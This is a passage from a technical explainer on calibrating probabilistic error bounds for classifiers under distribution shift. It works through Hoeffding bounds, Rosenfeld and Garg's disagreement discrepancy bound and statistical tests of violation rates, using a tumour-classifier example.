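# Calibration of probabilistic error bounds under distribution shift: observed and desired violation rates

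## What an error bound promises and what counts as a violation

A probabilistic error bound is an upper limit on how often a classifier makes mistakes. It comes with a small number, delta, which is the maximum allowed probability that the limit is too low. Such bounds are routine when a classifier is used on the same kind of data it was tested on, and researchers have tried since at least 2006 to extend them to different kinds of data. One recent attempt is the disagreement discrepancy bound, which Rosenfeld and Garg introduced in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023). Researchers can check such a bound by applying it in many situations where the true error is known and comparing delta with the share of situations in which the true error exceeds the bound.

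Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to flag tumour tissue in microscope images and tests it on its own labelled images, and a second hospital then wants to use it. The first hospital's images and their correct labels follow one probability distribution, the source. The second hospital has a different scanner, staining routine and patients, so its images and labels follow a different distribution, the target. This difference is called distribution shift. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) splits it into a change in the inputs and a change in how labels depend on the inputs. Moving a classifier between hospitals can easily involve both.

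Mistakes here are 0-1 errors, so a wrong label scores one, however near the miss, and a right label scores zero. The true error is the probability that the classifier mislabels a new case from a given distribution. It can't be observed directly, so a bound is an attempt to draw a conclusion about it from the share of wrong labels in a sample.

### A bound with no shift

Suppose the first hospital sets aside 1,000 labelled images not used in training, and the classifier gets 80 of them wrong, for an observed error of 8%. The true error at that hospital may be higher, because these images may have been easier than usual.

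Hoeffding's inequality, from 1963, limits how much luck of this sort to expect. For n independent cases that each score zero or one, the probability that the observed error falls short of the true error by t or more is at most exp(-2nt²). Setting this expression equal to delta and solving for t gives the margin to add:

true error ≤ observed error + sqrt(ln(1/delta) / (2n)), with probability at least 1 - delta.

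With n = 1,000 and delta = 0.05, the margin is sqrt(ln(20)/2000), about 0.039, and the bound is 11.9%. The margin grows slowly as delta shrinks, to 0.048 at delta = 0.01 and 0.059 at delta = 0.001, because it depends on delta only through a logarithm.

The 5% refers to the randomness in drawing the sample. The classifier and the hospital's distribution are fixed, so the true error is a single unknown number. If a thousand interns each drew their own 1,000 images from this hospital and computed their own bound, the method guarantees that, on average, at most 50 of them would get a bound below the true error. Each such case is a violation. The violation rate is the share of interns with a violation, and the coverage is the remaining share. An intern who gets a bound of 11.9% cannot tell from that number whether it is a violation.

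The bound depends on two conditions. In *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, Langford (2005) describes independent draws from the distribution as the only unverifiable assumption in the setting. He also requires whoever builds the classifier to commit to it before seeing the test cases. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives its hold-out bound in the same order, first fixing the classifier and then treating the held-out cases as random. If a team tries fifty models on the same 1,000 images and keeps the best, it has chosen the model after seeing the test results, so the formula no longer applies to that model.

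Far fewer than 50 interns would actually see a violation. If the true error is 10%, a violation needs 61 or fewer mistakes where 100 are expected, and the binomial probability of that is below one in 100,000. Even at a true error of 50%, where the sampling noise is greatest, the probability is only about 0.7%. Hoeffding's inequality is needlessly cautious because it uses only the fact that each score lies between zero and one, and ignores how little the scores vary when errors are rare. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) also points this out.

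Langford's preferred alternative uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation. The bound is the largest true error rate at which a result as good as the observed one would still have probability of at least delta. For 80 mistakes in 1,000 at delta = 0.05, this gives roughly 9.6%, where Hoeffding's inequality gives 11.9%. For no mistakes, it gives 0.3% instead of 3.9%. Langford calls the exact version essentially perfectly tight because, once the true error is large enough, it fails a delta portion of the time. Both versions carry the same guarantee, but the Hoeffding version would be violated much less often, so a low violation count may only reflect a loose inequality.

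### Moving to the second hospital

Suppose the classifier's true error at the second hospital is 20%. The interns at the first hospital still compute bounds near 12%, and almost all of them are below 20%. Lowering delta to 0.001 raises the typical bound to about 14%, which is still too low. Collecting more images at the first hospital only shrinks the margin around the first hospital's error estimate. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it only applies to error at the first hospital. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues note in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that the held-out estimate is no longer valid once the distribution shifts.

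A thousand labelled images from the second hospital would solve the problem, because the calculation above would then apply to the target. But labelling takes pathologists' time, and Garg and colleagues describe fresh target labels as prohibitively expensive in general. A hospital usually has many new images but no labels for them.

That pile shows which images now turn up, but not which of them contain tumours. Suppose half of the first hospital's 1,000 images held a tumour, and the 80 mistakes were 75 missed tumours and 5 false alarms. The classifier then flagged 43% of images there, compared with 9.4% at the second hospital. If we look only at the flags and treat the sample rates as exact, two accounts could explain that drop.

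- Tumours are rarer at the second hospital, in 10% of images, but each kind of tissue looks as it did before. The classifier still misses 15% of tumours and still raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy images. Its error is 2.4%. The literature calls this label shift.
- The mix of images has changed, but an image of a given appearance is as likely to contain a tumour as before. At the first hospital 75 of the 570 unflagged images held one, about 13%. The second hospital has proportionally many more unflagged images, and the error is about 12%. This is covariate shift.

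Both accounts are consistent with every number the hospital can observe, but one error is five times the other, and the larger is just above the source bound of 11.9%.

Richer data would not settle which account is right. Garg and colleagues build a similar pair from two overlapping bell curves, and the two accounts give different errors for every classifier even when the source distribution and the target inputs are known perfectly. They show more generally that, without assumptions about the classifier, target accuracy can be determined only when the assumptions about the shift allow only one way for target labels to depend on target inputs. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reaches a matching conclusion for methods that return a set of plausible labels. Under an unrestricted shift, more unlabelled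 inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution but give no information about the labelling. Chen and Xia add a difficulty that a new scanner could well produce. If the target contains images unlike any in the source, the source data do not define the old labelling rule for those images, so nobody can estimate from samples how much the rule has changed for them.

Any error bound below 100% that is computed from unlabelled target data needs an assumption about the shift. Rosenfeld and Garg call bounding error this way "fundamentally impossible without assumptions". They add, rightly it seems, that relying on an estimator because it did well in past experiments is also an assumption, though an unstated one. Their own bound assumes, roughly, that if a second classifier is trained to disagree with the first on target data, treating its predictions as the correct labels gives at least as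 large a rise in the first classifier's error as the true labels do.

The resulting guarantee is that, if the assumption holds, the bound fails with probability at most delta. Delta accounts only for bad luck in sampling, not for the chance that the assumption is false. A user who reads delta = 0.01 as "99% safe" is implicitly treating that chance as zero.

### Valid, calibrated, conservative, vacuous

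A bounding procedure is valid at a given delta if its violation rate is at or below delta. It is calibrated if the rate equals delta, and conservative if the rate is well below delta. With delta = 0.05 and a true error of 50%, Langford's exact bound is close to calibrated, and the Hoeffding bound is conservative, with a violation rate of 0.7%. A procedure with a violation rate of 12% would not be valid at this delta.

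These terms describe a procedure over many uses, but published usage is looser. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) calls a single bound invalid when the true error exceeds it, which is a violation in the sense used above. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) likewise counts "valid" predictions one at a time. The two usages are consistent because a valid procedure at delta = 0.05 can still produce some invalid bounds.

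Whether a bound is vacuous, by contrast, depends only on its value. A bound of 100% error is vacuous because no error rate can exceed it. A procedure that always gave this bound would be valid at every delta, but useless. Similarly, Han and colleagues note that a prediction set containing every label always includes the right one. Small samples push valid bounds toward vacuity. Some of the shifts in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments have as few as 68 test images, and Hoeffding's margin for 68 cases at delta = 0.01 is 18 percentage points. For a single case at delta = 0.05, the margin exceeds 100 percentage points, and *Understanding Understanding* (2024) notes that bounds with such values are uninformative.

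A violation rate means little without a measure of how high the bounds are. Gorriz reports both coverage and tightness, which is the distance from the true error up to the bound.

Calibration also has an older and more common meaning in machine learning, which concerns a classifier's confidence scores. A classifier is calibrated in that sense if it is right on, say, 90% of the images to which it assigns 90% confidence. Calibration of a bound is measured over whole evaluations of a model, each with one bound and one true error, rather than over single images.

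Hoeffding's bound uses only the count of right and wrong labels, so it can be valid even for a severely overconfident classifier. Calibration matters when a method estimates accuracy from the classifier's scores, for instance by averaging its confidence over the new images. Such an estimate depends on the scores staying calibrated on the target, but Garg and colleagues and Rosenfeld and Garg both observe that deep networks calibrated on source data typically do not stay calibrated. Checking calibration on the target requires the rate of correct labels at each level of confidence, and *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) identifies the missing target labels as the main obstacle to computing it.

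### One shift many times, or many shifts once

The interns in the example all drew their samples from the same hospital. Likewise, the theorem fixes one model, one source and one target, and assumes a fresh sample on each repetition. The theorem for the disagreement discrepancy bound has the same form, where delta limits the probability of a violation over random draws of labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

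Researchers test these bounds on many benchmark datasets rather than by repeatedly redrawing the sample from one shift. The datasets have target labels, which researchers hide while computing the bound and then use to check whether it held. Each shift-model pair, meaning one trained model on one source-target combination, contributes one bound and one true error to the tally. Marchant and colleagues compare bounds in this way over 130 such pairs.

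Suppose 100 hospitals each compute a bound at delta = 0.05, and two bounds fail. Every bound may have had a 2% chance of failing, and two happened to fail. Or 98 of the bounds may have had no chance of failing, while the other two relied on an assumption that was false at their hospitals and would have failed on any sample. The observed violation rate is 2% in both cases, which is below delta, but in the second case the theorem's guarantee does not hold at two of the hospitals.

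If the violation probability is at most delta for every pair, then the expected share of violations across all pairs is also at most delta, because an average cannot exceed its largest member. An observed rate too far above delta to be luck is therefore evidence that the guarantee fails for some pairs, but a rate below delta is not evidence that it holds for all of them, since pairs with few violations can offset pairs with many. Rosenfeld and Garg call their bound empirically valid, but "not in the sense that each individual shift's error is upper bounded"; they claim only that the overall rate of violations stays within delta.

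The second hospital wants to know the risk for its own images. A benchmark's violation rate measures that risk only if the hospital's shift resembles a random draw from the benchmark's shifts, and nobody chose those by sampling the shifts that hospitals face. Rosenfeld and Garg, for example, took their source and target domains from those commonly used in earlier studies.

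## How the disagreement discrepancy bound uses delta

Rosenfeld and Garg's bound is the sum of three numbers: the classifier's observed error on labelled source images, its observed discrepancy with a critic, and a margin for sampling error. Delta appears only in the margin. A hospital can compute all three numbers without target labels.

### From an identity to a critic

The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers is the rate at which they disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source. Now treat the true labels as the output of a classifier that never errs. A model's disagreement with that classifier is the model's error, so its discrepancy with the true labels is the rise in its error from source to target:

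target error = source error + discrepancy between the model and the true labels.

If the tumour classifier's error is 8% at the first hospital and 20% at the second, this discrepancy is 12 percentage points. The identity holds by definition for every classifier and shift, but computing the last term requires target labels.

Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use a critic's predictions in place of the true labels. Suppose the critic disagrees with the tumour classifier on 3% of source images and 25% of target images, a discrepancy of 22 points. If the critic were right about every image, the classifier's error would rise by 22 points between the hospitals. If the actual rise is no larger, the target error is at most the 8% source error plus 22 points, or 30%.

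Agreement with the classifier on the source matters as much as disagreement on the target. A critic that contradicted the classifier on every image from both hospitals would have a discrepancy of zero. A useful critic agrees with the classifier on the source, where the classifier is mostly right, so it roughly fits the source labels. If the critic's labels were correct on the target, the classifier's error there would be as high as possible.

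### The critic assumption

The argument works only if the critic's discrepancy with the model is at least as large as that of the true labels. Rosenfeld and Garg state a weaker and a stronger version of this assumption. The weaker version applies to the critic with the largest true discrepancy in a chosen class. Their class consists of linear classifiers that take as input either the network's internal features or its logits, the raw per-class scores from which the network picks a label. If the true labelling rule belongs to this class, the weaker version holds, because that critic's discrepancy is at least as large as any other member's.

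Finding the best critic is intractable, so the bound relies on the stronger version, which concerns the critic that training produces. The weaker version implies only that, with high probability, this critic falls short by no more than two extra terms. One term shrinks as the samples grow. The other depends on how closely the surrogate loss, the smooth function that training optimises, tracks the actual count of disagreements. Rosenfeld and Garg leave both terms out because the bound held without them on the benchmarks they tested, but they do not prove that the terms can be dropped.

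The paper's main reason for believing the assumption is that the true labels are never the worst case. Nobody chose them to make this classifier wrong, whereas the critic is trained to find labels that do. The paper adds that worst-case labels would give exactly 0% accuracy on the target, which does not happen in practice.

This argument is persuasive but incomplete, because the critic is not the worst case over all labellings either. It is a linear function, found by imperfect optimisation and penalised for disagreeing with the classifier on the source, so the true labels could be far from the worst case and still have a larger discrepancy than the critic. In the first version of their paper, Rosenfeld and Garg addressed this by arguing that if every reasonably simple labelling that fits the source data implies a low target error, then a low target error is more likely than a very complex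 true labelling. That seems sensible, but they attach no probability to it, so it cannot be part of delta.

The assumption is also easier to accept if the same image would get the same label at both hospitals. Rosenfeld and Garg represent the true labels as one fixed function of the image. Mishra and Liu allow two labelling functions and add a term, lambda, to the bound. Lambda is the smallest combined source and target error that any single classifier in the class can achieve. Computing lambda requires target labels, so in practice they assume a common labelling function, which makes lambda zero.

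Suppose the second hospital's pathologists call borderline tissue a tumour and the first hospital's do not. The identity still holds, because the rise in error includes the effect of the changed labels. But the critic assumption becomes much harder to believe, because training pushes the critic to agree with the classifier on this kind of tissue.

### Older bounds based on divergence

Researchers used worst-case disagreement to bound target error before 2023. H-divergence, from 2006, measures how well the classifiers in a class H can tell source inputs from target inputs. HΔH-divergence, a 2010 refinement, measures how well the disagreements between pairs of classifiers in H separate the target from the source. The resulting bounds hold for every classifier in H at once, and evaluating them requires searching over all pairs. Rosenfeld and Garg fix one member of the pair, the classifier being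 evaluated, and search only for the other.

They describe the older bounds as usually vacuous and give an example with points on a plane. A straight line separates the source points from the target points perfectly, so both divergences take their maximum value of 1, whichever classifier is under evaluation. The discrepancy bound, however, depends on the classifier. For one classifier, the worst-case linear critic gives a discrepancy of about 0.5, and the bound is about 50% error. For another, a linear critic can agree with the classifier on every source point and disagree on every target point, so the bound is 100%. This bound is vacuous but justified, because a simple rule that fits the source data would make that classifier wrong on the whole target.

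### Theorem 3.6 and its proof

Rosenfeld and Garg's main result, their Theorem 3.6, is that under the stronger critic assumption, with probability at least 1 - delta,

target error ≤ observed source error + observed discrepancy with the critic + sqrt((n_S + 4 n_T) ln(1/delta) / (2 n_S n_T)).

Here n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target samples. Marchant and colleagues restate the theorem with separate training and test sets, which makes clear that n_S and n_T count only test samples, not the images used to train the critic.

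The first line of the proof uses the critic assumption to reduce the problem to estimating one sum: the true source error, plus the true rate of disagreement with the critic on the target, minus the same rate on the source. The rest of the proof bounds how far the observed sum can fall below the true one.

Each source image affects both the source error and the source disagreement, which enter the sum with opposite signs. The proof therefore gives each source image a single score:

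- +1 if the classifier is wrong and the critic agrees with it
- -1 if the classifier is right and the critic disagrees with it
- 0 in every other case

The sum uses the average of these scores, so one source image can contribute anything from -1/n_S to 1/n_S, a range of 2/n_S. A target image scores 1 if the classifier and critic disagree and 0 if they agree, so its range is only 1/n_T. (The formula in Rosenfeld and Garg's first version omitted the case in which classifier and critic give two different wrong labels. The score there is zero, so the result was unaffected.)

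Hoeffding's inequality also has a form for independent terms with different ranges. The probability that their sum falls short of its expected value by t or more is at most exp(-2t² / R), where R is the sum of the squared ranges. In this case

R = n_S × (2/n_S)² + n_T × (1/n_T)² = 4/n_S + 1/n_T.

Setting the probability equal to delta and solving for t gives the square root in the theorem. The factor 4 is the square of the 2 in the source range, so source sampling adds four times as much to R as target sampling when the samples are the same size. For a fixed total number of images, the margin is smallest with twice as many source images as target images.

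### How large the margin is

The square root is the concentration term, and it is the only place where delta enters. It takes the following values, as fractions of 1:

| delta | 1,000 source, 1,000 target | 10,000 source, 10,000 target | 1,000 source, 68 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.087 | 0.027 | 0.167 |
| 0.01 | 0.107 | 0.034 | 0.208 |
| 0.001 | 0.131 | 0.042 | 0.254 |
| 10^-6 | 0.186 | 0.059 | 0.359 |

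From the top row to the bottom, delta falls by a factor of 50,000, while the term only about doubles. Ten times as much data divides the term by about 3.2. The last column uses the smallest target sample in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, and they note that the term dominates the bound at that size. Extra source images would barely reduce the term there, since it would still be 0.184 at delta = 0.01 with an unlimited supply.

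For the tumour classifier, with 1,000 images from each hospital and delta = 0.01, the bound is 8% + 22% + 10.7% = 40.7%. The true error is 20%.

Hoeffding's inequality is as conservative here as it was for the bound without a shift. In this example, at most 11% of source images can have a nonzero score, because the classifier gets 8% wrong and the critic disagrees with it on 3%. The standard deviation of the observed sum is then about 1.7 percentage points, and the margin is about six times that. Even if the critic's discrepancy only just matched that of the true labels, the chance of a violation would be below one in a million, while the theorem allows one in a hundred.

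If a shift violates the bound, the critic assumption probably failed, because with a margin this large, sampling alone should produce almost no violations. Rosenfeld and Garg write that, under their theorem, chance in the samples determines which shifts violate the bound, rather than a property of the shifts themselves. That follows if the critic assumption always holds.

### What delta leaves out

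Delta covers only sampling error, not the possibility that the critic assumption is false. Once the classifier and the critic are fixed, the assumption either holds or fails for a given pair of hospitals, and drawing new evaluation images does not change this.

Suppose training had produced a weaker critic that contradicts the classifier on 4% of source images and 9% of target images. Its discrepancy is 5 points, a shortfall of 7 points from the true labels' 12. With 1,000 images from each hospital and delta = 0.01, a typical bound is 8% + 5% + 10.7% = 23.7%. This is above the true error of 20% only because the 10.7-point margin is larger than the shortfall. With 10,000 images from each hospital and the same delta, a typical bound is 16.4%, and nearly every draw gives a violation.

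Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge how much rests on the assumption. Their Remark 3.7 is that, apart from finite-sample terms, the critic assumption is equivalent to the bound itself. To see why, drop the margin and use true values throughout. The bound then reads

source error + discrepancy with the true labels ≤ source error + discrepancy with the critic,

where the left-hand side is the target error, by the identity. Subtracting the source error from both sides leaves the critic assumption. With unlimited data, then, anyone who assumes the condition has assumed the conclusion. The theorem's own contribution is a correct allowance for limited data.

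The restatement is still useful because the condition is concrete enough to judge in advance. Rosenfeld and Garg used it to predict problems with domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target data hard to tell apart in the model's internal features.

The equivalence also lets researchers test the assumption afterwards, once they have target labels. They check whether the observed target error lies below the observed source error plus the critic's observed discrepancy, by at least

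sqrt(2 (n_S + n_T) ln(1/delta) / (n_S n_T)).

If the observed gap is at least as large as the required gap, the critic assumption holds, unless the sample was of a kind that has probability at most delta. The required gap is larger than the concentration term because the target error is also estimated from the sample, so each target image's term also has a range of 2/n_T. With 1,000 images on each side and delta = 10^-6, the required gap is 23.5 percentage points.

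Rosenfeld and Garg ran this test at delta = 10^-6 on models trained without domain-adversarial methods. They excluded shifts with fewer than 500 target samples, which made up a little over 20% of the total. Among the rest, the test confirmed the assumption for 55.7% of shifts with critics on features and 25.7% with critics on logits. Most of the bounds they report use logits, for which the assumption is unconfirmed on about three-quarters of the shifts tested.

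As they point out, a shift that fails the test is not evidence against the assumption, because the gap may be too small to detect. The test can confirm the assumption only where the critic overshoots by a wide margin. It is least informative about tight bounds, where a shortfall would matter more.

### Training and choosing the critic

To compute the bound, a researcher freezes the network and trains a linear critic on its features or logits to reproduce the classifier's predictions on source images and contradict them on target images. Rosenfeld and Garg repeat the training from several random starting points and with several training settings, and keep the critic with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. Mishra and Liu choose from 30 critics trained on the same data. Marchant and colleagues also train 30 critics, each for 100 passes through the data, in their experiments with deliberately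 altered target images. The researcher needs true labels only at the end, to measure the classifier's source error on held-out images.

A critic on features has more freedom than one on logits, so it can usually reach a larger discrepancy. This makes the assumption more plausible but raises the bound. Excluding domain-adversarial models, the average gap between predicted and true accuracy in Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments was 28 percentage points with features and 15 with logits.

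They argue that logits should be enough because the features of trained networks tend to vary in few independent directions, often not many more than the number of classes. When they instead kept progressively fewer of the features' main directions of variation, the bounds fell until they failed on a large fraction of shifts. The concentration term is the same in all these variants, so a user who looked only at delta would not see that their risks differ.

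The discrepancy in the bound must be measured on held-out data, because a critic can fit its own training images very closely. Across Rosenfeld and Garg's datasets, the discrepancy averaged 0.83 on training data and 0.33 on test data. Using the training figure would typically add about 50 percentage points to the bound and often make it vacuous.

Using the same held-out images to choose the critic and to compute the bound causes a subtler problem. The proof assumes that the critic was fixed before the evaluation images arrived, which is false if the researcher used those images to pick the best of 30. The team that kept the best of fifty models made the same mistake, and their bound was too low because they favoured models whose observed error was low by luck. Here the error is in the other direction, since choosing the critic with the largest observed discrepancy tends to make the bound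 too high.

The guarantee still holds when the researcher chooses the critic with the largest observed discrepancy out of 30. Consider the critic with the largest true discrepancy. It was trained without the held-out images, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, and a bound based on it would fail with probability at most delta. The chosen critic's observed discrepancy is at least as large as this critic's, so its bound is at least as high and can fail only when the other bound fails. The researcher therefore doesn't need to correct for trying 30 critics, and the critic assumption has to hold only for the one with the largest true discrepancy.

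This makes the bound somewhat looser. In the tumour example, with 1,000 images on each side, the upward bias would be about 3 percentage points if the 30 critics were equally good and their sampling errors were independent. The bias should be smaller for critics trained on the same data, because their sampling errors largely coincide.

Rosenfeld and Garg suggest splitting the held-out data in two when there is enough of it, using one part to choose between critics trained on different losses and the other to measure the chosen critic's discrepancy. Splitting satisfies the proof's condition exactly. But cutting 1,000 images per side to 500 raises the concentration term at delta = 0.01 from 0.107 to 0.152, an increase larger than the bias that splitting removes. Using the same data for both steps also lowers the observed violation rate, so it could not cause an excess of violations, although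 it could hide one.

Reusing source data to choose the classifier itself is riskier. Rosenfeld and Garg use performance on held-out source data to pick training settings for their domain adaptation methods, which also train on unlabelled target data. If the same source images then supply the source error in the bound, that error, and therefore the bound, will tend to be too low. The effect is probably small with few settings and many images, but it makes violations more likely, and delta does not account for it.

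## How to compute a violation curve and test it for a real excess

A violation curve, which plots the observed violation rate against delta, takes little computation because delta affects only the concentration term. It is harder to tell whether a curve above the line y = x is due to chance or to a guarantee that doesn't hold, especially at small deltas, where the result depends on a few pairs.

### From gaps to a curve

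The procedure has four steps:

1. For each shift-model pair, measure the model's error on held-out source images and its discrepancy with the critic on held-out source and target images. Their sum is the bound without its concentration term.
2. Use the benchmark's hidden target labels to measure the model's target error, and subtract the sum from step 1. The result is the gap, G.
3. For each delta of interest, compute the concentration term. The pair is a violation at that delta if G is larger than the term.
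4. Divide the number of violations by the number of pairs, and plot this rate against delta.

A pair with a zero or negative gap is never a violation. For the others, let c = (n_S + 4 n_T) / (2 n_S n_T), where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target test images. The concentration term is then sqrt(c ln(1/delta)), and a pair is a violation when

G > sqrt(c ln(1/delta)).

Squaring both sides and solving for delta gives

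delta > exp(-G²/c).

The right-hand side is the pair's critical delta. The bound holds at every delta up to this value and fails at every delta above it, so one number per pair is enough to draw the whole curve. The formula is a rearrangement of Rosenfeld and Garg's Theorem 3.6 and is not itself a published result.

With 1,000 test images on each side, c is 0.0025. A gap of 8 percentage points then gives a critical delta of about 0.077, a gap of 12 points gives 0.003, and a gap of 15 points gives 0.0001. Suppose a benchmark has 90 pairs, which is about the size of Rosenfeld and Garg's main tally. Three pairs have these gaps, and the other 87 have negative ones. The curve then takes these values:

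| delta | violations | observed violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 0.01 | 2 | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 1.1% |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0% |

The violation rate is a third of delta when delta is 0.1, about twice delta when it is 0.01, and eleven times delta when it is 0.001. A researcher who checked only delta = 0.1 would call the bound conservative and miss the excess violations at the smaller values.

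The critical delta is also a p-value for the critic assumption on that pair. A p-value is a number computed from data that, if the hypothesis being tested is true, has probability at most x of being x or less, for every x between 0 and 1. If the critic assumption holds for a pair, then by the theorem a violation at delta has probability at most delta. A violation at delta means the critical delta is below delta, so the critical delta meets this definition. Pairs without a positive gap get a p-value of 1.

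The violation curve therefore shows, for each delta, the share of pairs whose p-value is less than delta. This is the empirical distribution function of the p-values. If the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the curve would follow y = x apart from random scatter.

These p-values are very conservative because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative. In the tumour example, the part of the bound that comes from data had a standard deviation of about 1.7 percentage points. A gap of 8 points is more than four standard deviations, yet its critical delta is still as high as 0.077.

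A small critical delta can mean that the critic assumption is false, but it can also come from reusing the source test images to choose the classifier, which tends to make the bound too low.

### Reading the curve

The points on a violation curve are not independent, because every pair that is a violation at delta = 0.001 is also one at 0.01 and at 0.1. A single pair can therefore produce a long stretch of excess. In the example, the pair with the 15-point gap keeps the curve above the line from delta = 0.00012 to 0.011 by itself.

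This makes the curve different from the usual calibration plot for forecasts. *Plots of the cumulative differences between observed and expected values* (Tygert, 2020) describes how the usual plot sorts forecasts into bins by predicted probability, so each forecast affects one point. Tygert proposes a cumulative plot instead, and warns that its random fluctuations can look like a steady drift over short stretches even when the forecasts are well calibrated. The warning applies equally to violation curves.

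Small deltas need a logarithmic axis. On a linear axis from 0 to 1, all deltas below 0.01 fall in the leftmost hundredth of the plot, while a logarithmic axis gives each factor of ten the same width. If both axes are logarithmic, y = x is still a straight line, but a logarithmic axis has no zero, so rates of zero need a separate mark.

With 90 pairs, the smallest nonzero rate is 1.1%. For any delta below that, the curve is either at zero or above the line, so it cannot match the line even if the bound is calibrated. At delta = 0.01, one violation puts the curve above the line. If every pair failed with probability 1%, the chance of one or more violations would be 1 - 0.99^90, or about 0.6. A calibrated bound would therefore show an apparent excess at this delta more often than not.

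A less visible problem is that pairs with few target images pull the observed violation rate down. With 1,000 source and 68 target images, a pair needs a gap of almost 21 percentage points to be a violation at delta = 0.01. Such pairs rarely add a violation but still count in the denominator, and they provide little evidence about the critic assumption. It would make sense to draw the violation curve both with and without them.

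### When the true error is an estimate

The algebra above assumes the true target error is known, but a benchmark only provides an estimate from a finite number of labelled images. If the true error is 20%, an estimate from 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and one from 68 images about 4.9 points. Some bounds could therefore appear violated only because the estimate was too high by chance.

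Rosenfeld and Garg's test for confirming the critic assumption allows for this by using a wider margin than the concentration term. The proof of their Corollary E.1, which justifies the test, also works in the other direction. If the assumption holds, the probability is at most delta that the measured target error exceeds the bound, computed without its concentration term, by more than this wider margin.

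Allowing for measurement error in the p-values requires replacing c with 2 (n_S + n_T) / (n_S n_T). With 1,000 images on each side, c rises from 0.0025 to 0.004, and the critical deltas for gaps of 8, 12 and 15 points become 0.20, 0.027 and 0.0036. The last is about thirty times its earlier value, so the correction matters most for the pairs that seemed to give the strongest evidence against the bound.

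If the benchmark has spare labelled target images, a researcher can avoid much of the loss by estimating the target error on m separate images. Each image adds a term with range 1/m to the sum in Hoeffding's inequality, so c becomes (4/n_S + 1/n_T + 1/m) / 2. With 10,000 spare images and 1,000 in each of the other samples, c is 0.00255, and the critical delta for the 15-point gap is back to about 0.00015.

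The plain curve shows how often the bound fell below the measured error, which is a fair description of the benchmark results. For claims about the assumption, the corrected curve is the one to use.

### Testing the count at one delta

Suppose a researcher fixes delta in advance and finds k violations among n independent pairs. If each pair had a violation probability of exactly delta, the number of violations would follow a binomial distribution, and the chance of k or more would be

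the sum, for i from k to n, of (n choose i) × delta^i × (1 - delta)^(n-i).

A value below, say, 5% is evidence of a real excess. The test remains sound if some pairs have smaller violation probabilities, because that only makes large counts less likely. For 90 independent pairs, it gives these thresholds:

| delta | expected violations | chance of at least one | smallest count significant at 5% |
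|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | over 99.9% | 15 (16.7%) |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 99% | 9 (10%) |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 60% | 4 (4.4%) |
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 8.6% | 2 (2.2%) |

The example with three positive gaps had two violations at delta = 0.01, and a calibrated bound would have at least two 23% of the time. The example had one violation at delta = 0.001, and a calibrated bound would have at least one 8.6% of the time. Neither count is significant, even though the violation rate is twice delta at 0.01 and eleven times delta at 0.001.

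The test also misses real failures. If every pair had a violation probability of 3%, three times what delta = 0.01 allows, four or more violations would occur in only 28% of benchmarks of this size. A result of "no significant excess" at this delta is therefore weak evidence that the bound holds.

Bank regulators use the same count and have the same difficulty telling accurate models from inaccurate ones. A bank's value-at-risk forecast is a daily loss that the bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. Supervisors count the days with larger losses, called exceptions. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists the binomial probabilities for 250 days. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would wrongly reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models whose true exception rate is 3%. Raising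 the cut-off to seven would reduce false rejections to 1.4% but increase false acceptances to 37.5%.

No single cut-off keeps both errors low, so the Committee uses three zones. Up to four exceptions in 250 days is green, five to nine is amber, and ten or more is red. The Committee also gives a rule for other sample sizes, which for 90 pairs at delta = 0.01 makes up to two violations green, three to five amber, and six or more red. An amber zone seems sensible for error bounds too, as a signal to collect more pairs before deciding.

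A common statistical test for these counts comes from Kupiec's *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models* (1995). It compares the probability of the observed count under the promised rate with its probability under the rate that fits best. In the notation used here, the statistic is

-2 ln[ delta^k (1 - delta)^(n-k) / ( (k/n)^k (1 - k/n)^(n-k) ) ].

For large independent samples, Kupiec's statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so values above 3.84 are significant at 5%. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) states the alternative hypothesis as any difference from the desired rate. This two-sided test suits a bank, which loses money by holding too much capital, but an error bound is still valid when its violation rate is below delta. With no violations in 90 pairs at delta = 0.05, the statistic is 9.2, so Kupiec's test would reject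 the bound for being too conservative. The one-sided binomial tail tests only for too many violations, and it needs no large-sample approximation.

Kupiec's test also has limited power. In *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, Lopez (1998) simulated a portfolio 1,000 times and applied the test to seven inaccurate risk models. One assumed a variance of 1 when the long-run variance was 1.5, and the test detected the error in only 52% of simulations. Across the seven models, the detection rate ranged from 5% to 82%.

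### Confidence limits and sample sizes

A confidence limit is often more informative than a yes-or-no test result, because it shows which violation rates are consistent with the data. The standard choice is the Clopper-Pearson limit, which is Langford's exact bound for a classifier's error with pairs in place of images and violations in place of mistakes. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin, Khider and Bauer, 2026) gives a formula that most statistical software can compute. For k violations in n pairs, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the 95% quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n - k.

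With no violations, the upper limit is 1 - 0.05^(1/n), or about 3.3% for 90 pairs. Observing no violations at delta = 0.01 is therefore compatible with a true violation rate of three times delta. With one violation in 90 pairs, the lower limit is 0.06% and the upper limit is 5.2%, so the true rate could be below 0.1% or above 5%.

The same formula gives the number of clean pairs needed to support a small delta:

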